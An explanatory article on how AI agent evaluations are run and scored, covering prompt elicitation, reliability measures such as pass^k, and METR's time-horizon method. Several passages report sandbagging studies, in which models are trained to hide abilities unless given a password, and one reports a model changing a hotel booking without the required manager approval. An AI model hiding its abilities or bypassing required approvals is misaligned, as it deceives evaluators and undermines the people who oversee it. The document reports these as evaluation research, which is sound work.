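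Counting a task as solved when any answer is right assumes that somebody can recognise the right one. Programmers often have tests for this, but someone who needs a model to answer the questions in Humanity's Last Exam has no answer key. On that benchmark, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model got feedback from the harness on whether it was right, and 9.3 points when it did not. Success rates fell on most of the benchmarks when the researchers scored only the first or the last answer. A travel agency would need this stricter scoring, because travellers would have to cancel any wrong bookings the agent made.

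### Fine-tuning and hidden abilities

If no prompt works, the evaluator can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of the task. Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether this recovers hidden abilities by training models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They used the score with the password to measure the hidden ability, then tried to recover that ability without the password.

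For programming and mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries little information. Examples from a mediocre model recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many the researchers used.

Reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise correct answers but no examples of them, recovered most of the programming ability. It did poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that training had almost no correct solutions to reward. The same problem could affect tests of very hard tasks, where good examples are scarce and early successes are rare.

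These were small models from 2023 and 2024 with a simple lock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting two teams against each other. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during an evaluation. One team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which underperformed unless given a password. The other team tried to find those two using transcripts, prompts and measurements of the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly.

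The team then received permission to train the models. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Training was therefore much better for recovering an ability than for proving that a model had hidden it. Demonstrations from tasks on which the models were not underperforming did not restore performance. Greenblatt and colleagues had found the same, although examples from one locked subject often unlocked another.

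Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already produce from training that extends what it can produce. One example is unlikely to teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example is good evidence that the model already had the ability. It is less clear whether the Qwen model whose TravelPlanner score rose after training on 300 planning problems learned to plan better or only to apply what it already knew more consistently.

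### Prompts that supply the answer

An evaluator who tries hard not to underestimate a model can end up doing the task for it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore require a "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself provide the ability being tested. In their example, a prompt may ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but may not include a French–English dictionary.

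Zheng and colleagues built a harness that makes a model divide a request into subtasks and check the finished work against the request. On 104 everyday tasks, GLM-5.2 scored 0.771 without these two stages, 0.804 with either one and 0.821 with both, while the average time per task rose from 28 to 54 minutes. Because the model writes the subtasks itself, the higher score is still evidence that it can plan, but not that it would plan or check its work without being told to. If the evaluator had written the subtasks, the test would mostly have measured how well the model carries out a plan.

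Worked examples can give away even more. *The Double Measurement Confound* cites a finding that the official examples for *τ*-bench's airline tasks overlap with the test tasks.

A prompt can also supply the goal. An agent may persist because the prompt told it never to give up, and critics raise a similar objection to experiments in which models schemed after being told to put one goal above everything else. Such instructions are harmless when testing whether a model can do something, but they spoil a test of what it tends to do.

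Running the same tasks with several prompts shows how much of a behaviour comes from the wording. Suppose the evaluator wants to know whether the Lisbon agent looks for the cheapest trip or settles for any that fits the budget:

| Prompt | Invented wording added to the traveller's request | What a thorough search would show |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | "List every three-star hotel, add the cheapest flights to each, and book the lowest total." | The agent can carry out a search that someone else designed |
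| Weaker | "Look at more than one hotel." | The agent can turn a hint into a method |
| Neutral | Nothing | The agent searches thoroughly on the strength of the request alone |
| Opposed | "Any trip within the budget will do. Don't spend long on it." | The agent's habit of searching outweighs a contrary instruction |

If the agent searches thoroughly only with the leading prompt, it has the ability but does not use it unless told to. If it searches with the neutral prompt and stops with the opposed one, it is responding sensibly to what the traveller wants. The opposed prompt still shows how easily a sentence can change the result. As with a supplied plan, some runs should pair the neutral prompt with irrelevant text of similar length.

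The remaining control is to choose the prompt using tasks that are not in the final test. If an agent has an even chance of passing each of 100 tasks whatever the wording, an evaluator who tries 50 prompts on those tasks and reports the best score will report about 61% rather than 50%, through luck alone. METR (2024) therefore recommends adjusting prompts and tools on a separate development set and using the test set only for the final score. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also separates the two sets to prevent leakage. It also recommends setting a baseline, running a pilot, fixing gross failures and recording the techniques that did not help, so that colleagues do not repeat them.

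### How two models can change places

In this invented example, an evaluator gives two models 100 trips to book and repeats the runs enough times that chance barely affects the results. There are two harnesses, a plain loop and one that adds a notes file.

| Setup | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop, 10 million tokens | 60% | 50% |
| Loop with notes, 10 million tokens | 66% | 72% |
| Loop with notes, 1 million tokens | 58% | 45% |

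Model B compares many options before it books. This works well with a notes file and plenty of tokens, but without notes it loses its earlier findings, and with a small budget it runs out of tokens before booking anything. An evaluator who used only the plain loop, or only the small budget, would have ranked Model A first.

*MedicalHarness* (2026) describes a way to divide such differences between model and harness. Leaving out chance, each score is the sum of four parts:

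score = μ + α + β + γ.

μ is the overall average, α is the model's average advantage, β is the harness's average advantage, and γ is the remainder, which arises because a harness suits a particular model. In the two rows with 10 million tokens, μ is 62. Model A averages 63, so its α is +1, and the plain loop averages 55, so its β is −7. μ, α and β add up to 56, but Model A scored 60 in the plain loop, so γ is +4.

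Squaring each part and summing over the four scores gives 4 for the models, 196 for the harnesses and 64 for the fit between model and harness. The harness share includes the last two, so it is 260 out of 264, or 98%.

Suppose the evaluator adds a much weaker Model C, which scores 10% in the plain loop and 24% with notes. The total variation rises to 3,062, nearly all of it because C is so far behind, and the harness share falls to 12%. But A and B still change places as before. A harness share therefore describes only the particular models and harnesses tested, and a low share in a study of very unequal models does not guarantee that the top models would keep their order under a different harness.

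### What a report has to state

Readers can interpret Model B's 72% only if they know how the evaluator got it. The report should give:

- the full prompt, including any examples, and the tasks used to choose it;
- the exact model, its reasoning setting and any fine-tuning;
- the tools, the harness and its version, and what the agent could remember;
- the limits on tokens, time and turns, with scores at several budgets where possible;
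- the number of attempts, any feedback between them, and how the evaluator chose the answer to score;
- how many failed runs ended because they reached a limit.

The last item indicates whether a larger budget might help. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, about a third of those on TerminalBench used up all their tokens, while every run on HealthBench ended because the model kept repeating the same answer.

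The right setup also depends on what the evaluator wants to know:

| Question | Suitable setup |
|---|---|
| What is the most this model could do? | The best prompts and harness found on separate tasks, a budget raised until the score stops improving, several attempts, and fine-tuning if the people of concern could do it |
| How well will it work for ordinary users? | The product's own harness, requests as users write them, a budget they would pay for, and one attempt with only the feedback they could give |
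| Which model is better? | Several harnesses for every model, equal effort on prompts, the same range of budgets, and separate results for each harness |

Using one harness for every model may still be unfair, because the harness can suit one model better than another. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. A travel agency choosing between two finished products can ignore this problem, because each product comes with the harness the agency would use.

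## Repeating runs and reporting reliability

Even when the prompt, harness and budget stay the same, the Lisbon agent may book the right trip in one run and the wrong one in the next. A single run doesn't show how much of the score is due to luck. A travel agency also can't tell from one run whether the agent always fails on the same few requests or occasionally fails on any of them.

### Why identical runs differ

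A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, which should make them identical, because computers round the results of long calculations, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one is picked.

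One changed token can affect the rest of a run because the model bases everything it writes next on the text so far. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task, both at temperature zero. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The "Let me search" run looked in a single file and put its new code in the wrong place, while the "Let me check" run searched the whole directory and solved the task. For another model, DeepSWE-preview, pairs of runs typically diverged at the fifth token at temperature 1 and at the 56th at temperature zero.

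The agent's environment varies too. Websites change, search services time out, and the simulated customer in τ-bench words the same request differently each time. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds the scoring method as a source of randomness, since a language model used as a grader may score the same answer inconsistently.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures summarise repeated runs. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. To estimate them for one task, the evaluator runs it n times and counts the successes, c. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of those runs. C(n − c, k) of the choices contain only failures and C(c, k) contain only successes, so

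pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

The benchmark's score is the average over all its tasks.

Suppose the Lisbon agent succeeds in six of eight runs. Its single-run success rate is 6/8, or 75%. Only two runs failed, so any four of the eight include at least one success, and pass@4 is 100%. By contrast, pass^4 is C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 15/70, or about 21%.

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 32% here, is a simpler calculation, but it overestimates pass^4 on average. If an agent's true success rate is 75%, its true pass^4 is 32%. Over many batches of eight runs, this shortcut would average about 39%, while the formula would average 32%.

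The two measures also distinguish agents with the same average:

| | Success in single runs | Expected pass@4 | Expected pass^4 | Expected pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 99.6% | 32% | 10% |
| Always succeeds on three quarters of tasks, never on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Both agents would get about 25 of 100 bookings wrong. A travel agency could find out which requests the agent in the bottom row fails on and give those to a person. It couldn't do this with the other agent, which is equally likely to fail on any booking.

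### τ-bench and its successors

In 2024, Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones it rarely or never completed, to find ambiguous instructions for the simulated customers.

GPT-4o solved 61% of the shop tasks in single runs and scored roughly 25% on pass^8, which puts it between the two invented agents. If it had a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely. On the airline tasks, it solved 35% in single runs.

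Models have since far surpassed those results. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added technical support for telephone customers, in which the simulated customer also has tools and the agent must guide their use. Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 96.7%. An average this high guarantees some reliability. Even if each failure fell in a different set of four runs, pass^4 would be at least 100 − 4 × 3.3, or about 87%.

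The banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) are much harder because the agent must find the bank's rules in about 700 linked documents. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, reports in *τ-knowledge* that the best model at the launch in March 2026 was GPT-5.2, with 25.5% in single runs and 9.3% for pass^4. A few months later, GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, but no pass^k scores.

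The best recent data on repeated runs come from Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A program checked the final records for missing, wrong and unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of single runs and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%. The gap was much wider on pass^20, the share of tasks solved in all 20 runs, where Opus scored 47.5% and Kimi 17.6%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 runs but only 10.9% every time.

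In one of these tasks, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, a change that needs a manager's approval under company policy. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 runs. The Microsoft team then trained the model by reinforcement learning on other tasks, using the same kind of check as the reward. Afterwards it left the booking unchanged in all 20 runs, and the number of tasks it passed every time rose from 38 to 107. Li and colleagues' figure for the untrained model corresponds to 55 tasks, probably because the two evaluations used different settings, but the gain is large against either baseline.

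Newer models still fail to complete tasks reliably. In November 2026, UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reported on ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving email, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

### Has reliability kept pace with accuracy?

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one kind of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University take four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

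| Dimension | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when nothing changes? | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, changed data formats and deliberate tool errors |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
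| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Another language model reads the transcript |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, reduced to 26 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

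Accuracy rose steadily over two years of releases, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating their average success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed. Most models handled tool errors well, yet several did much worse on GAIA when the researchers reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways.

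Part of the lag comes from how the researchers measure consistency. If p is the success rate on one task, that task scores

(2p − 1)².

Consistency of outcomes is 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0 on that task, although it has become more useful. On Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* dashboard, which uses all 50 tasks, the least accurate of 13 agents succeeds 21.3% of the time and has the highest consistency, 0.72. The most accurate succeeds 58.8% of the time and has a consistency of 0.62.

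The researchers chose this design to measure reliability separately from ability. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Someone deciding whether to use an agent usually cares more about how many tasks it solves on every run, and progress can look faster on that measure. In the banking tasks, pass^4 more than doubled while the single-run rate rose by less than half. Robustness to tool errors was also close to its maximum already, so the combined reliability score had less room to grow. The lack of progress in recognising individual failures is harder to explain away, and it matters a great deal when nobody checks the agent's work.

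### How far a single score can move

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the effect of chance on results across a whole benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 software repair tasks. They tested three open-weight models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Temperature zero did not make the scores more stable, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness. An evaluator who chooses temperature zero for repeatability may therefore test a worse agent.

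Differences of two or three points between agents, which developers often present as progress, can therefore arise by chance when each agent has gone through the benchmark once. The number of repetitions needed depends on the standard deviation of the scores, σ, and the difference to detect, δ. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each agent has to go through the whole benchmark about

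n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 · σ²/δ²

times. The median standard deviation in the study was 1.5 points. Detecting a two-point difference then takes nine repetitions per agent, and a one-point difference takes 36.

### More runs or more tasks

Those repetitions show which agent is better on the same 500 tasks. But an evaluator usually wants to know how an agent will do on similar tasks outside the test, and the choice of tasks adds random variation to that estimate.

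If an agent solves a share p of T independent tasks, with one run each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/T). For an agent that solves 60% of 50 tasks, this is √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, either way, so the result is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 74%.

Published rankings often rest on samples of this size. Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard gives each agent one run on each of 50 tasks, and its top eight entries lie between 48% and 56%, a spread of four tasks. Because all the agents face the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. Even so, suppose the agents at 56% and 48% disagree on ten tasks, with the first solving seven and the second solving the other three. Ten fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly about a third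 of the time. The banking benchmark has 97 tasks, according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), so the gap of 0.8 percentage points between its top three models is less than one task.

Repeating the tasks reduces only part of this uncertainty. With n runs of each of T tasks, the variance of the average score is

B/T + W/(T·n),

where B measures how much the success rate differs between tasks and W how much the result varies between runs of one task. More runs shrink only the W term. For an agent with a 60% average, B and W add up to 0.24. If they are equal, at 0.12 each, the intervals are:

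| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | ±10.1 points |
| 50 | unlimited | unlimited | ±9.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | ±4.3 points |

For the same 500 runs, adding new tasks reduces the uncertainty far more than repeating old ones. But the evaluator can't estimate pass^k with only one run per task, so a good test needs both many tasks and repeated runs. If the agency handles only those 50 kinds of request, the B term drops out, and ten runs of each narrow the interval to about ±3 points.

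*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes reporting the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. This is B/(B + W), where B is the variance between tasks and W is the variance between runs of the same task. It is 0 for an agent with the same chance of success on every task, and 1 for an agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others.

The calculation for 50 tasks also assumed that they were independent. Suppose they are really ten trips with five variants each, such as the Lisbon trip with different dates. An agent that misreads the hotel rules may fail all five variants, so the variants provide less information than five unrelated tasks. With m tasks in each group and a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of

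√(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 1.73, so an interval of ±14 points widens to about ±24. If variants of the same trip always succeed or fail together, the evaluator effectively has only ten tasks, and the interval is ±30 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as finding that correctly grouped standard errors can be more than three times as large as ungrouped ones.

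Runs of the same task form a group too. An evaluator who treated 50 tasks with ten runs each as 500 independent results would report ±4.3 points instead of ±10.1. A simple remedy is to average the results within each group, then calculate the standard error from the group averages.

### Which measure suits which use

pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out a successful run at little cost, such as a validator or a thorough set of software tests. But the result is only as good as the checker. If it accepts some wrong answers, extra attempts also give the agent more chances to get a wrong answer through.

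pass^k suits work that the agent repeats without anyone checking it. If the Lisbon agent makes the same kind of booking for eight travellers, pass^8 estimates the chance that all eight get the right trip. A single traveller who uses the agent once faces the ordinary single-run failure rate, and an agency that wants to know how many refunds to expect also needs that rate. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants, whose work a person reviews, and agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own. Time horizons involve the same choice, since evaluators report them at both 50% and 80% success.

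High reliability takes many runs to establish. If an agent succeeds in all n runs of a task, the lowest success rate compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 37% for three runs, the number of seeds in YC-Bench, and 86% for 20 runs. An agency would need about 300 runs without a failure to show at least 99% success on one kind of booking.

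## Measuring the length of task a model can finish

A 60% success rate on one benchmark is comparable to 60% on another only if the tasks are equally hard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that works across tasks of very different difficulty. It estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of finishing, measured by the time skilled people take.

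### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Infer from examples how to convert data to another format, and write a program that does it (56 minutes) |
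| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Solve an open-ended engineering problem in machine-learning research |

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. The professionals generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people finished a task in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, its length is 60 minutes, whereas the ordinary average would be 70.

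The agents then attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent now gets six runs per task. A program scores them, and reviewers check any run in which the agent may have cheated. METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the S-shaped curve from psychometrics. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which happens when

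β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*. The longer time is 5.5 times the shorter, or 2.45 doublings, so β is about 0.56, and each doubling in task length multiplied GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. On a task of four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon, it had roughly a 36% chance of success.

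All these times are human working times. If a person needs 40 minutes to book the Lisbon trip and the agent needs five, the task still counts as 40 minutes long. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go. People often misread a two-hour horizon as meaning that an agent can work alone for two hours.

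An evaluator also cannot make a long task by stringing short ones together. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier faults can understand.

A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether an agent solves half of the tasks every time or all of them half the time. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^k on these tasks would therefore level off at about a third as k grew.

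### From minutes to a working week

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models when Kwa and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. They estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives later figures from METR's chart:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
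|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's figure is higher here than in 2025 because METR recalculated it. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the new estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old confidence intervals.

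The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the seven-month doubling rate, moving from the low end to the high end would take more than two years. The interval is this wide because the suite had become too easy for the model. An evaluator needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails to find the task length at which success falls to 50%, and Opus solved some of the hardest ones. METR researcher David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Since May 2026, METR's page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

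METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had already calculated growth of about tenfold a year from the January data, which is equivalent to doubling every 3.6 months.

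Forecasts from the slower trend have not held up. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, the trend in early 2026 pointed to a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, or about half a working week. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon is now 40 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month around the middle of 2027. This projection assumes a constant rate, though the rate has already changed once, and the newest horizons depend on tasks whose human completion times are partly estimates.

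The November tests also included work that calls for judgement, where models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Progress has probably been faster on problems with checkable answers because developers train models heavily on them. A horizon of a week on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that a model can do a week's work choosing what to research.

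### Does an agent fail at a constant rate?

METR chose its curve because it fits the data, without a theory of why longer tasks are harder. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, proposed a simple theory in 2025. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the time a human would need for the task, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The model uses the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps.

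If λ is the failure rate per minute, the chance of getting through a task of t minutes is e^(−λt). This equals 50% when t = ln(2)/λ, so

P(success) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is again the 50% horizon. Setting the left side to 0.8 gives

t = h · log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32h.

If the model is correct, the 80% horizon should always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which can be checked against METR's figures. For GPT-5, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes, but METR measured 25. For OpenAI's o3, which had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, the prediction is 30 minutes, but METR measured 20. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons across the models they tested, a ratio of 0.2.

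The two curves for GPT-5 differ in both directions:

| Chance of success | Task length at a constant failure rate | Task length on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3 hours | 12.5 hours |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

On METR's curve, GPT-5 fails more of the short tasks than Ord's model predicts and solves more of the long ones. (METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result.)

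A single failure rate for all tasks therefore fits badly, but errors may still accumulate steadily within each task. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but the rate is ten times as high on half of the tasks, perhaps because they involve unfamiliar software. Averaged over both halves, its 80% horizon is only about 0.24 times its 50% horizon, because it often fails early on the difficult tasks but still finishes some long tasks in the easy half. Errors in the human timings also lower the ratio, because a task listed at one hour may really take 20 minutes or three hours.

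There is good evidence that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty. GPT-5 consistently succeeds at some two-hour tasks and consistently fails at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that repeated runs of one model on one task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. A curve based only on how long tasks take humans would predict about 60%, assuming the runs are independent.

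*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) later compared two curves using Project Euler, a public collection of mathematical problems that people usually solve with a short program. It fitted both METR's curve and one in which success declines exponentially with human time, as in Ord's. The two ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the choice of curve matters a great deal to someone who needs 99% success, because the two horizons for GPT-5 differ fourfold at that level and little data supports either.

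### How far to trust the human times

The whole scale depends on a small number of human timings. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, estimates that each HCAST task had about three successful attempts, by people recruited mainly through the professional networks of METR's staff. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so taking longer on a task earned them more. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

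Hourly pay could well have lengthened the times, though METR also paid bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for quick and successful work. METR expects its times to be longer than an expert would need, because the people it hired came to each task without background. But METR averages only the successful attempts, which made up 286 of the 558 at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Many of the people who failed would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes hard tasks look shorter. It's hard to tell which error is larger.

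Some errors in the human times would hardly affect the growth rate. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would affect the growth rate more. If the true times rose only eightfold for every tenfold increase in the recorded times, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be four months.

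An error of this kind is most likely among the longest tasks, where measurements are scarcest. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that only five had measured lengths, while the rest had estimates. These long tasks also determine the horizons of the newest models.

Evidence that doesn't depend on METR's timings also supports fast growth in time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of about five months on a different benchmark, though a language model estimated how long the tasks would take humans. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but the horizons varied widely. I put much more weight on the exponential growth than on any single horizon.

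The length of a task also depends on who does it. On a small set of METR's own software repairs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If maintainers' times were used instead, GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would fall to between 8 and 27 minutes. METR therefore suggests reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

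### Tidy tasks

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists several ways they differ from ordinary work. A program can score every task, no other agents are involved, few tasks limit resources or penalize a single mistake, and little changes unless the agent acts. The Lisbon trip would not meet several of these conditions, since seats sell out and a wrong booking costs money.

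Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 such features, which they call messiness. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, and none of the models they tested in early 2025 solved more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues also found that success rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau. Both points can be right, because Witkin's concerns how much models can do and the other concerns how fast they are improving. However, even the messier tasks could be scored by a program, so the results don't show how fast models improve at work that can't be scored that way.

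Some success may also come from memory. Witkin matched 35 of the HCAST task families in the study to METR's records and found that 11 had public solutions. Models may have seen these solutions in training, which would inflate their measured horizons. This could also exaggerate the growth in horizons if newer models have memorised more of the solutions than older ones did.

### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

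METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. In simplified form, they replaced METR's curve with

P(success) = σ(α − β·f(log₂ t)),

where α is the model's ability and f converts human time into difficulty. METR's version makes f a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as longer tasks never became easier on average, and also allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

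The fitted line was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight outside that range, so a typical 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

On all 12 of the researchers' measures, the new curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than the straight line did. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The old and new curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the result changes estimates for the GPT-4 period more than current ones. It also weakens the test of Ord's model a little, because GPT-5's 80%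 horizon of 25 minutes lies in the flat region, where a small change in the success rate can change the horizon a lot.

Nguyen and Fithian then compared the models' abilities, α, with METR's horizons and found them almost identical after rescaling. So METR's chart may be a good record of how capable models are, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

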